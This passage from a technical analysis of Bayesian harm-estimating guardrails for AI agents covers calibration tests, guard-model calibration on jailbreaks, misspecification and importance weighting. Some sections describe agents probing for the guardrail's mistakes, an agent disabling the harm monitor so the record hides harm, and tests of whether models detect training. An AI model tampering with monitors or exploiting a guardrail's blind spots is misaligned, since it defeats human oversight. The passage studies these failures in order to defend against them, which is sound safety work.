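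Counting samples doesn't test the tail well either, because even a perfect sampler will rarely produce the least probable graphs. But for graphs this small, a tester can calculate q, the sampler's exact probability, for every graph, including the least probable ones. This means adding up the probabilities of all the routes by which the sampler could build the graph. A five-variable graph has at most ten arrows, so those routes pass through at most 1,024 graphs, counting the finished one. The tester can then find the worst ratio between p and q, which the plausible-set rule depends on.

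A good ratio at this size would be encouraging but wouldn't show much about larger problems. A million training paths could visit every five-variable graph about 34 times on average. With ten variables, a billion paths would reach at most one graph in four billion, so the network would have to generalize to nearly all of them.

### From central regions to rare harms

The trust-crisis study tested regions at levels from 5% to 95%, which suits a scientist who wants to report the likely range of a parameter. A guardrail often depends on what lies outside such a region. In the server example, the smallest set of theories with at least 95% of the posterior contains the temporary-files and logs theories but excludes the live-data theory, whether q gives it a probability of 2%, one in a million or zero. A 95% coverage test therefore can't distinguish these posteriors, although they imply very different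 risks.

Testers can go further into the tail when simulations take little compute. With an amortized network, Hermans and colleagues could run 100,000 coverage tests in hours or a few days. The network's 99.9% regions should miss the truth about 100 times, and 200 misses would be clear evidence of overconfidence. But most test runs of this size, like most training sets of this size, would not include a theory with a prior of one in a million.

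Richer theories also make the regions harder to compute. The study scored every point on a grid of parameter values, which grows exponentially with the number of parameters. At 100 values each, three parameters need a million points and ten need 10²⁰. Structured theories such as programs don't fit on a grid. A tester can still use SBC on them, with the probability q assigns to a theory as the single number, if the network can calculate that probability.

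A test of the plausible-set rule could simulate many datasets from a dangerous theory, rather than from theories drawn from the prior, and count how often q gives that theory a probability below α. By Proposition 4.2, the exact posterior of the true theory falls below δ times its prior in at most a share δ of datasets. A clearly higher failure rate for q would show that the guarantee does not hold for the network. With δ at 0.05, 59 datasets without a failure are enough to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

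This test would take few resources for each theory, and it would directly measure the error that matters most. None of the three studies reports such a test. The tester would have to repeat it for every dangerous theory of interest, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

A tester could instead ignore the posterior and count how often the actions that the guardrail accepts cause harm. If the true harm rate is 0.001, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. So confirming a rate below 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 harm-free trials, or about 4,700 trials in total if one causes harm. Confirming a rate below one in a million takes about three million harm-free trials.

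A guardrail needs to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true harm rate is one in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without harm. For a 90% chance, its harm rate must be no higher than about one in 28,000.

The trials must also be independent and resemble deployment, which means including any agent that would search for the guardrail's mistakes. Trials involving catastrophic harms would have to be simulated, so the result would also depend on whether the simulator represents the danger correctly.

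### When underconfidence is the safer error

Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence is worse than underconfidence in science, because wrongly excluding a true value can send research in the wrong direction, while failing to exclude a false one mostly wastes time. By the same reasoning, a guardrail that rules out too few theories would block some harmless actions but miss fewer dangerous ones.

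This is largely right for the plausible-set rule. Even returning the prior would keep τ* in the set, because the floor is only δ times the prior of τ*. Balanced training is meant to produce posteriors that lie between the prior and the exact posterior. The exact posterior of τ* stays above the floor with probability at least 1 − δ, so any value between the two does as well. The guarantee would therefore still hold, with more false alarms, if balanced training produced such posteriors on every observation, but the theorems behind it establish that tendency only on average.

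The argument fails when the evidence points towards danger and the guardrail averages harm. In the lamp example, the flicker raises the average risk of a dangerous shock from 0.6% to 2.1%. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would therefore stop someone from reaching into the socket if it used the exact posterior. An underconfident posterior that raised the probability of damaged wiring to only 3%, instead of 7%, would put the risk at 0.9%, and the guardrail would let the person go ahead.

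For a continuous parameter, the effect of underconfidence on a risk estimate depends on where the dangerous values are. Suppose the exact posterior for the pressure in a tank is a bell curve centered on 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and an underconfident network gives a standard deviation of 3. If the tank fails above 13, the network overestimates the risk as 16% instead of 0.1%. If a resonance makes the tank fail between 9 and 11, the network underestimates the risk as 26% instead of 68%. A coverage test would rate the network as conservative in both cases because its credible regions are too wide, even though it underestimates the second risk by more than half.

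## How well calibrated language models are as harm estimators

The simulators in the calibration studies have few parameters, and researchers know exactly how they produce data. A guardrail for a general AI system would have to assign probabilities to statements such as "the script follows links into the live database", and its designers would probably start from a language model. Nobody can compute an exact posterior over all such statements, so most experiments with language models test for properties that a good posterior would have.

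### Sampling explanations

Hu, Jain and colleagues provide the nearest precedent for a sampler over ordinary language. They fine-tuned language models of up to six billion parameters with a GFlowNet objective, and measured the distance between sampler and target on a toy task, generating a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original model produced some numbers far more often than others, and the KL divergence from its output to the uniform distribution was 3.37. Fine-tuning cut this to 0.0000975. If they calculated that figure from the 512,000 numbers they plotted, it is no larger than a perfect sampler would show by chance.

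This result is excellent, but the target was easy. Every number has a probability of about 1%, so there were no rarer numbers for the sampler to miss.

The experiments with explanations measured whether the output was useful. In one, the model generated a reason before classifying a movie review as objective or subjective. With ten labeled examples, its accuracy was 71%, compared with 64% for ordinary fine-tuning, but with 50 examples ordinary fine-tuning was slightly more accurate. In another, the model learned to work through sums of three or four numbers with a simple calculator. Its accuracy on sums of five numbers was then 41%, compared with 13% for ordinary fine-tuning.

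Task accuracy is weak evidence that each explanation has the right probability. For each review, the model sampled ten reasons and took a majority vote among the resulting answers. A reason with a posterior probability of 2% would be missing from ten draws 82% of the time, and would usually be outvoted when it did appear. That hardly matters for movie reviews, but in the server example a theory with 2% probability accounts for most of the risk. Hu, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't correct miscalibration in the language model itself.

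*Proof Flow* (2024) applies the same kind of fine-tuning to formal proofs, aiming to sample them in proportion to their reward. Counting the theorems such a sampler proves wouldn't measure its posterior accuracy either, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how likely the sampler was to find it.

### A task with a known posterior

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with an exact posterior. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, and the user's weight on each feature takes one of five values. That makes at most 625 theories about the user, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly.

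The main comparison was between two versions of Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model, one trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations and the other on users' true choices. The first agreed with the program 84% of the time and the second 69%, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the first version disagreed, it usually picked the program's second choice rather than its third. Changing the order of the evidence did not significantly change either version's accuracy, as Bayes' rule requires.

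Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained simple read-outs called linear probes to recover the probabilities of the user's preferences from the networks' internal activations. At the best layer, the average KL divergence from the exact posterior was 0.35 for the first version and 0.45 for the second. Either error could hide the loss of a dangerous theory, since cutting the probability of the live-data theory in the server example to one in a million adds only 0.18 to the divergence. The recovered probabilities also had little to do with behavior, because networks with more accurate probabilities on a given case did not make recommendations closer to the program's.

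This is fairly good evidence that a language model can learn to approximate Bayesian updating on a narrow task. However, the better version was trained to imitate an exact Bayesian program. A guardrail's designers would have no such program, so they would have to use training closer to the second version's.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

Suppose a guardrail queries a language model for the probability that a cleanup script will delete customer data and gets 0.4%. It then queries the probability that the script will leave all customer data intact and gets 95%, which implies a 5% risk. If the threshold C for blocking an action is 1%, the guardrail allows the script under the first wording and blocks it under the second. Averaging over a posterior can't produce probabilities that conflict like this, whatever the prior.

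*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, the discrepancy was 0.293 when measured from the probabilities of the answer's first token, and 0.122 when the model wrote out a probability. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for set types of question, had a smaller discrepancy of 0.064, but this was still more than six times a threshold of 0.01. Jev's probabilities for three mutually exclusive options that covered every case added up to 1.14.

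Conditional probabilities have a similar problem. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models separately for the probabilities of individual statements and for the probability of one given another. For every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly consistent. Exact consistency is a strict standard, and the adjustments needed to reach it were typically modest. But an adjustment that is modest for general use can be large for a guardrail with a threshold of 1% or lower.

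A limited literature search in October 2026 found no comparable measurement for paraphrases. This gap matters because an agent that writes its own proposals can choose among many wordings of the same action.

Consistency checks don't require knowing the correct answers, so a guardrail could run them on live queries. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes how to ask a model for the probabilities of many related events and use a linear program, a standard optimization method, to check whether any one probability distribution fits them all. A failed check would be a good reason to reject the action or investigate further.

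Passing a consistency check is weaker evidence than failing one. A model that gives harm a probability of 0.1% and no harm 99.9% is perfectly consistent even if the true risk is 60%. Some consistency measures are also easy to satisfy. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) points out that if a measure penalizes a model only when its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to more than one, any model that assigns little probability to both gets a perfect score.

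### Predictable changes of belief

A Bayesian's beliefs change with evidence, but the expected change is always zero. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 30% and expects to put it at 40% tomorrow should move to 40% now. This is the martingale property, and it gives another test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes experiments in which models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given a series of observations and generated more. A model learns nothing about the world from data it has made up, so on average its predictions should stay the same. After 50 coin flips, most models passed this test when they generated 25 more flips, but they failed more often when they generated 100. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a medical task that used sentences about symptoms and disease.

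These models are old. Long runs are also a demanding test because a small chance of error at each step adds up, which is why Falck and colleagues mostly used shorter runs.

More recent results are somewhat better. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while seeing their own earlier answers. In their main example, the probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Fine-tuning the models to match their own later probabilities greatly reduced the drift.

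Less drift did not always mean better calibration. Kim and colleagues note that a model can settle on a stable belief that is wrong. They measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. With five sample answers in the prompt, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model had a lower ECE than the ordinary model on all three benchmarks. With one sample answer, fine-tuning lowered the ECE from 25 points to 12 on one benchmark but raised it on the other two, from 13 to 19 and from 10.7 to 11.4.

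Longer reasoning can also push a model further towards its first opinion. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting, disputed questions of value and decisions about academic papers. At each stage of the reasoning, a separate language model rated how strongly the text supported a claim. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, a higher initial rating predicted a more positive change in the rating. The effect was small in forecasting, where an initial rating ten points higher predicted a change about 0.4 points more positive per step, but it can build up over many steps.

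In forecasting, set-ups with larger scores also made less accurate predictions, which suggests that a positive score there is not just a harmless effect of, for example, reasoning correcting a model's initial overcaution. If a guardrail's model has the same tendency, giving it more time to reason about an action that looks safe at first may lower its risk estimate without any new evidence. He and colleagues found no significant effect in forecasting when two copies of a model debated each other, so the way the reasoning is organized may matter.

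### Guard models

Many developers already use guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label a user's prompt or another model's reply as safe or unsafe. They are classifiers rather than posterior samplers, because they label text directly without proposing theories about what might happen or weighing those theories against evidence. Their failures therefore don't show that a well-trained posterior would fail in the same way.

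The failures still apply to the short-term version of the Scientist AI, which would also be a fine-tuned language model. They indicate what can go wrong when a Predictor answers a harm query directly, since it too would produce a probability from text in one step.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4 points, and MD-Judge had the lowest for replies, at 11.4. Several models, including WildGuard, gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence but were wrong more often than that confidence implied.

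Calibration was much worse on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Llama Guard's ECE was 69 points, compared with an average of 28.5 on the ordinary prompt benchmarks, and Llama Guard 3's was 46, compared with 16. The guard models' ECE also varied with the model that wrote the reply, although some of these comparisons used fewer than 50 replies, so they are noisy.

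Another test gave Llama Guard 3 an empty reply to classify. An empty reply is harmless whatever the user asked for, but the model's average probability of "safe" was 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. The model was partly classifying the request instead of the reply, and adjusting its confidence would not fix that.

Newer guard models are better calibrated, but not well enough for a low threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which had the best average ECE in the paper's tests, at 8.75 points. Qwen3Guard classified prompts and replies very well, but it had a substantially higher ECE and made more errors with over 90% confidence. A model can classify well with poorly calibrated probabilities because it only needs to score most harmful texts on the correct side of a single cutoff.

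ECE is a poor guide to rare harms. Suppose a guard model gives every request in a large group a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and 1% of them are. The model underestimates the risk tenfold, yet its ECE is only 0.9 points, far better than any of these averages. ECE also counts underconfidence as an error. On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 35 points but scored 92.8% on F1, which combines missed harms and false alarms. That F1 score implies that at least 86% of its labels were correct, so if both figures are right, most of the ECE must come from correct answers given with too little confidence.

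### Recalibration on familiar and unfamiliar data

Developers can adjust a guard model's probabilities after training, usually by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant chosen to fit labeled examples. Dividing by 2 turns a 0.1% estimate of harm into about 3%, which would change the decision at a threshold of 1%. But temperature scaling doesn't change how requests rank by risk, so it can't correct a model that rates a dangerous request as safer than a harmless one.

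Liu and colleagues compared constants fitted to a different benchmark with constants fitted to 100 examples similar to the test data. The table gives the resulting ECE in points.

| Guard model and task | Original | Fitted to a different benchmark | Fitted to similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.6 | 26.0 | 19.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 20.5 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Llama Guard, replies | 14.2 | 14.0 | 11.6 |
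| Llama Guard 3, replies | 11.1 | 13.0 | 8.6 |

Recalibrating on similar examples helped in every case, while recalibrating on a different benchmark helped little and once made calibration worse. Another method needs no labeled examples and corrects for the probabilities a model gives to an empty input. It reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts for most models but raised WildGuard's from 14 points to 24. An agent looking for a harm estimator's mistakes would have good reason to propose actions unlike the recalibration examples, so an improvement on familiar data may not hold for those actions.

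A guardrail could instead use a second model to estimate when the first is wrong, which might help set a safety margin. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests such models on 13 datasets held out from their training. All of them did better than assuming the guardrail was always right, but the best average expected calibration error (ECE) was still 20.6 points, far too large a margin for a threshold of 1%.

### LawZero's experiments

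Only one of the three works listed on LawZero's research page reports experiments. The researchers disturbed the internal activations of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. The experiments could help reveal whether a model can detect that it is in training, but they don't measure the accuracy of harm estimates. The page lists no results from a trained Predictor or guardrail.

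## When the hypotheses or the training data do not match the world

The calibration tests of learned posteriors used observations from the same simulators that generated the networks' training data, and the harm bounds assume that the true theory is one of the candidates. Either condition can fail with real data. If no candidate is true, the exact posterior concentrates on the false theory that best fits the data, and even a perfect network would reproduce the mistake. If the real observations are unlike anything in the training data, the network has to extrapolate, and q can be far from the exact posterior, even when the exact posterior would have been good enough. Statisticians call both problems misspecification, but the two need different remedies.

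### The closest wrong theory

Suppose 99% of an AI system's past actions were of type A, with a harm probability of 0.001, and 1% were of type B, with a harm probability of 0.1. The record shows each action's type, but every candidate theory assumes all actions share one harm rate. The overall rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.002, so the posterior concentrates around that value. The figures in the table are based on a uniform prior over rates between 0 and 1 and on harms occurring about as often as expected.

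| Past cases | Harms | Average estimate of the common rate | Posterior probability that it exceeds 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.0098 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.0030 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.0021 | About 10⁻²² |

With C at 0.01, a guardrail that uses the average accepts type B actions, although their true risk is ten times the threshold. Its confidence increases as the data grow. The plausible-set rule soon accepts these actions too. After 10,000 cases, a theory with a common rate of 0.01 is about 10²¹ times less probable than the best-fitting one, so the rule excludes it unless α is extremely small.

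The estimates also look well calibrated on past data, because the guardrail predicts harm in about 0.2% of cases and harm occurred in 0.2%. The error shows up only when the mix of actions changes. If an agent switches entirely to type B after 10,000 cases, the guardrail will allow about 880 of them, causing about 88 harms, before its average passes C. After 100,000 cases, it will allow about 8,900 actions and 890 harms, because there is more old data to outweigh. Once the average passes C, the guardrail will block the harmless type A actions too.

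According to Bengio and colleagues' harm-bound paper, when the true theory τ* is not a candidate and the data are i.i.d., the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to τ* in KL divergence (relative entropy). This measure weights each type of observation by how often it occurs, so a theory can be badly wrong about 1% of cases and still be the closest.

Slower, more exact methods give the same answer. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) calls the result of MCMC under misspecification a "wrong-yet-interpretable estimate". Such an estimate is often good enough in science. Here, 0.002 is the correct rate of harm for past actions, but a guardrail needs the risk of the particular action it is checking.

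### Networks on unfamiliar data

A network's error under misspecification can be much harder to interpret. *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022) begins with a simple simulator that draws 100 numbers from a bell curve with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. The network receives the sample's mean and standard deviation. The "real" data contain extra noise, which at the second level of misspecification raises the standard deviation to about 2.2, roughly 17 standard errors from what the simulator normally produces.

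The exact posterior does fairly well. In this model, the spread of the numbers carries no information about the unknown mean, so the exact posterior centers on the sample mean even when the spread is strange. It is too narrow because the model assumes less noise than there is, and its 95% region contains the true mean only about 62% of the time. The networks did much worse. Neural posterior estimation and neural likelihood estimation put their probability on parameter ranges that didn't overlap.

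Networks retrained with different random seeds always lost a similar amount of accuracy, but nobody could predict where a particular network would go wrong, so a fixed correction would not work. Ordinary calibration tests rarely reveal these errors because simulated data seldom fall in the regions where the network extrapolates.

Cannon and colleagues then ran a larger benchmark on three simulators with one to five parameters. They altered 50 observations per task at four increasing levels of misspecification, and measured how often the networks' credible regions contained parameters drawn from the exact or near-exact posterior for the altered data. Because that posterior shares any error in the simulator, the comparison isolates the networks' own errors.

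The networks generally became more overconfident and less predictable as misspecification increased. One task imitated the market shock of February 2018 by changing the scale of 16 of the 100 observations in a financial series. No method performed satisfactorily on that task at every level of misspecification.

Averaging several networks helped in most settings but sometimes made the result less conservative than a typical single network's. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method meant to help networks generalize, improved neural posterior estimation substantially on the bell-curve task but not on the task with five parameters. Changes to the networks' size and design made no qualitative difference.

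Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) was often more robust than the networks. It was conservative at every level on the bell-curve task and only slightly overconfident at the highest level on the five-parameter task, but it also did badly on the financial series. ABC doesn't extrapolate, because it returns the nearest simulations even when none match the data.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2021) reports the same contrast in a psychological model of reaction times. When the model was right, the network and MCMC gave essentially equal posteriors. When the data included occasional slow responses from people whose minds had wandered, which the model didn't allow for, the two posteriors differed considerably.

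One proposed explanation for the errors networks make on very improbable data is that training ends too soon. A sufficiently flexible network at the true minimum of its loss would give the model's exact posterior even for these data, as long as they are possible under the model, but finite training barely covers them. A network can therefore be wrong about rare events that its simulator describes correctly, as well as about events the simulator gets wrong.

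More recent work hasn't overturned these findings. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on a software library for amortized inference, warns that when simulations differ from reality, q "may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update". *Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference*, a review post for the ICLR machine learning conference, lists biased posteriors and misleading uncertainty among the consequences of this mismatch.

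How much this mismatch affects a guardrail depends on how the guardrail was trained. Neural posterior estimation learns only from simulations, so it is fully exposed. A GFlowNet trained on the real dataset D avoids the gap between simulated and real data, but any network that amortizes over queries can still be given an action unlike those it was trained on. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that the Predictor's direct answers may be "brittle out of distribution", but they expect averaging over the Explainer's statements to improve generalization.

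### Detecting a mismatch

A guardrail could refuse to act on a posterior when the observations look unlike the training data. Schmitt and colleagues developed a detector for such observations that uses the output of a summary network, which compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers. A second network turns that list into a posterior. An extra term in the training loss makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard bell curve.

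At run time, the detector measures the distance between the summaries of the real data and those of simulated data. It uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. To set the alarm level, the user repeatedly simulates as many datasets as there are real ones and records how large the distance gets by chance. Setting the alarm at the distance that simulated data exceed 5% of the time gives a 5% false alarm rate.

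The detector examines the data before the posterior, so a distorted posterior can't affect its result. This is an advantage over checks that simulate new data from q and compare them with the real observations. A large distance can also mean that the data are possible but rare, in which case the network's posterior may be poor. Misspecification and rare data would both be good reasons for a guardrail to abstain.

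However, the summaries discard information, and a mismatch can be in the part they discard. Schmitt and colleagues give an example with two observations. The model assumes that each has a variance of 2, but the true variances are 1 and 3. The network only has to infer the mean, so the ideal summary is the average of the two observations. The variance of this average is (2 + 2)/4 = 1 under the model and (1 + 3)/4 = 1 in reality, so the detector finds no difference, however many datasets it checks.

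In that example the network still reproduces the model's exact posterior, so the error the detector missed is in the model. The detector would also miss the error in the guardrail that assumes a common harm rate. The number of cases and the number of harms are sufficient for that guardrail. If low rates are ordinary under the prior, 20 harms in 10,000 cases will look unremarkable. The sign of trouble is that half of the harms came from 1% of the actions, and an efficient summary for estimating a common rate would discard that information.

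Summaries with more numbers than the inference needs can reveal more mismatches. In the two-observation example, keeping both values would be enough to reveal the mismatch. But the designer has to decide which extra numbers to keep before knowing what will go wrong.

The detector is also weak when there are few real datasets. Schmitt and colleagues report that five datasets were enough to detect a misspecified model of COVID-19 outbreaks almost every time, using 192 learned summary statistics. But a guardrail would often have to judge a single new situation. Capable agents will also propose many harmless actions that look unfamiliar. Researchers have since developed further checks, including those in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (2025), which range from tests for local distortions in the data to tests of the whole model.

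### Making the network more robust

Designers can also train networks to tolerate a mismatch. The simplest way is to add noise or outliers to the simulator, so that strange data are no longer entirely new to the network. *BayesFlow 2* describes this as giving up some accuracy to tolerate a much larger share of corrupted data. The method works best when the designer can guess what the corruption will look like.

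Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, penalize summary statistics that make real data look different from simulations. They report robust results with several inference methods, including on radio measurements that their simulator was known to describe imperfectly, and little loss of accuracy when the simulator was right. The penalty makes sense when the differences are irrelevant to the inference, but a guardrail shouldn't be trained to ignore a log that looks strange because a script has begun to reach live data.

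Other methods require more computation for each new observation. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, report good results on artificially misspecified tasks where ordinary neural posterior estimation gave "misleading and erratic posteriors". Their method includes an MCMC step, which Schmitt and colleagues consider too slow for many uses of amortization. They cite a study of more than a million datasets for which MCMC would have taken years per model. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) presents a method that detects and corrects for misspecification but trains separately for each observation.

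Some mismatch is probably unavoidable. O'Callaghan (2025), in *Robust variational neural posterior estimation for simulation-based inference*, assumes that simulators always misrepresent reality to some degree. Cannon and colleagues ask whether the model's posterior is still the right target for the network once a user suspects that the model is wrong, and they leave the question open. Any other target would need new harm bounds.

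### When the record of harm is wrong

The data about harm may be faulty even when everything else is accurate. Schmitt and colleagues give systematic underreporting in a pandemic as an example of misspecification. If an action causes harm 2% of the time but the monitoring system catches only 40% of cases, the recorded rate is 0.8%, which is below a 1% threshold. A theory with a 0.8% harm rate and a perfect monitor and a theory with a 2% harm rate and this faulty monitor fit the record equally well. More data of the same kind won't distinguish them, so the prior determines how much weight each one gets.

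Tampering with the record of harm makes this harder. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories: τ*, in which the harm variable means "harm occurred", and τ†, in which it means "harm was recorded". While the recorder works, the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If the recorder fails, as it can after tampering, the data shift the posterior towards τ†, which is the wrong theory for a guardrail.

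Suppose both theories have a posterior of one half, and the agent then causes harm after disabling the monitor, but the record shows no harm. If that record had a probability of 1% under τ* and 100% under τ†, the posterior of τ* would fall to about 1%. A second such incident would reduce it to about 0.01%. The floor on the true theory's posterior doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the theory that generates the data, which is τ† from the moment the recorder fails.

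The guardrail's best chance is therefore to block the first act of tampering. Bengio and colleagues point out that the plausible set will contain both theories for as long as the recorder works, with a probability that approaches one as α approaches zero. If τ* treats tampering as harmful, the plausible-set rule will reject tampering. A guardrail that averages over the theories is less reliable. If τ*'s prior is 1,000 times smaller than τ†'s and only τ* predicts harm, the average risk of tampering is about 0.001, and the guardrail will allow it if C is 0.01.

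An amortized posterior q adds another weakness, because it could give τ* little or no probability without becoming any worse at predicting the data. A designer would have to check directly that q still gives τ* the probability it should have.

The 2026 design helps represent the difference between an operator's report of no harm and what actually happened. It records most text only as something that somebody wrote, so whether harm occurred remains a separate unknown. But the design treats direct measurements as facts, so a compromised sensor could still be a problem. Separating the report from the event also doesn't provide evidence about how they differ.

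### Can a broad prior contain the truth?

Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry that no candidate theory is true by including nearly every theory as a candidate. Requirement 3.11 in their 2026 paper is that at least one candidate causal model must be correct. In Remark 3.12, they support this by pointing out that the models are expressed in a very general language, which includes natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. By the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a program can carry out any definite procedure, this language should be able to express every known scientific model. A model's prior probability falls exponentially with its length.

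This handles the two-type example well. A theory with separate rates for types A and B gains about 0.0033 nats of log-likelihood per case over a theory with a common rate of 0.002. Even if describing the two types takes ten extra bits, which makes the theory's prior about 1,000 times smaller, it should catch up after about 2,100 cases. After that, more data will strengthen the correct estimate for type B instead of the wrong one.

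The example is easy because the record labels each action's type. If the dangerous actions instead share a feature of their code that takes 500 bits to describe, the expected wait is about 105,000 cases. If they also make up only one in 10,000 of all actions, the wait rises to more than nine million cases. Until then, a guardrail that averages over theories will keep underestimating the risk. The plausible-set rule could include the right theory from the start, but only with α below about 10⁻¹⁵⁰, which would bring back the problem of overcaution.

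A broad set of hypotheses can prevent a prior of zero on the truth, but the prior may still be far too small to be useful. A correct model may also be very long, because the paper's definition requires it to give the true probabilities of everything the system represents, including which facts end up in the dataset. A scientific theory that describes one domain well does much less than that. The point about known scientific models therefore makes Requirement 3.11 plausible but doesn't establish it. The paper acknowledges that the posterior can be mistaken under misspecification.

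A further requirement is that every future event follows a causal mechanism that already governs some past event. This is reasonable for physical laws but less obvious for a statement such as "running this script deletes customer data", which may become true when a company reorganizes its servers. A sufficiently deep model could explain the change through mechanisms that stay the same, but that model would be longer, and the Predictor would have to find it.

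Breadth also makes inference harder. Each additional bit of length doubles the number of possible programs. Some programs never finish running, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so nobody can compute the exact posterior over all programs, even with unlimited time. In practice, designers would limit program length or running time, which might exclude the true hypothesis. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) cautions scientists against adding complexity to their models indiscriminately, because it can obscure what they learn. For a guardrail, the larger problem is that a network has to cover many more theories in training.

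### What more computation can fix

The table uses the two-type example again, with a guardrail that has seen 10,000 cases. The true risk of a type B action is 0.1. The estimates before extra training are invented, and the estimates after it are close to the exact posterior average for a type B action.

| Candidate theories | Estimate before extra training | Estimate after extra training | Decision at C = 0.01 |
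|---|---|---|---|
| One common rate | 0.012 | 0.002 | Changes from reject to accept |
| Separate rates for A and B | 0.004 | 0.1 | Changes from accept to reject |

With separate rates, the extra training corrects a dangerous mistake, but with a common rate it removes an error that happened to make the guardrail safer. The training loss could fall in both cases, so the designer couldn't tell from it which had happened.

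The broad prior is meant to move from the first row to the second by turning missing theories into a problem that computation can reduce, but nobody has shown how much computation that would take for theories about the open world. Neither a broad prior nor more computation can correct faulty harm records, which require an independent source of evidence, such as a second monitor that the agent can't edit.

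A designer can partly check the network by running extra computation on a single query. If the estimate changes a lot, the network was probably wrong. If it stays the same, the network may be accurate, but every candidate theory could still be wrong about the danger.

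## Refining and checking the estimate before acting

A guardrail can draw candidate theories from an amortized sampler q, score each one against the data, and correct their probabilities before it allows an action. The scores come from the prior and the likelihood rather than from the network, so they can reveal some of the network's mistakes. This works only for theories that q samples, and only if the guardrail can compute their scores.

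### Importance weighting

Importance weighting gives each theory drawn from q the weight

weight = prior × likelihood / q(τ | D).

If q generates a theory too rarely, a large weight makes up for it. Each theory's share of the total weight estimates its exact posterior, and the average weight estimates the intractable sum in Bayes' rule.

Suppose that in the server example, q assigns the live-data theory a probability of 0.5% instead of 2%, and the guardrail draws 1,000 theories. The table shows a typical run, with invented scores.

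| Theory: the script deletes | Prior × likelihood | q | Draws | Weight per draw | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only temporary files | 0.0090 | 0.914 | 914 | 0.0098 | 90% |
| Some logs as well | 0.0008 | 0.081 | 81 | 0.0099 | 8% |
| Live data as well | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.0400 | 2% |

The average harm probability of the unweighted draws is 0.0043, so a guardrail with C set to 0.01 approves the script. Weighting the draws raises the average to the correct value, 0.0133, and the guardrail rejects the script.

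However, the live-data theory turns up three times or fewer in about 26% of runs, and the weighted average then falls below C. With so few theories, the guardrail can avoid most of these failures by ignoring how often it drew each theory. It divides each distinct theory's score by the total for all the distinct theories it drew. It then misses the danger only if it never draws the live-data theory, which happens in 0.7% of runs. When the posterior is spread over billions of theories, almost every draw is new, and the guardrail has to use the weights.

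Gravitational-wave astronomers use importance weighting on real signals. *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) combines it with neural posterior estimation. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) uses posteriors corrected this way as the reference for judging other networks on signals from the detectors' third observing run. The method suits this problem because physicists can calculate the likelihood of any proposed collision from equations for the signal and a model of the detector noise, and because a pair of merging black holes takes only about 15 numbers to describe.

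Ko and Domke offer importance weighting as an optional second stage for their general-purpose network. They report that the corrected posteriors match those from much longer runs of a standard MCMC method and take far less computation. They explain that neural posterior estimation is a good first stage because its loss encourages the approximate posterior q to cover the true posterior, and importance weights can only correct q in the regions it covers.

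This coverage has limits. In the earlier example of a script that may delete a million records, the best single bell curve makes large losses so improbable that the guardrail would need about 20 billion draws for a 95% chance of getting even one loss of 900,000 records or more.

### Diagnostics for the weights

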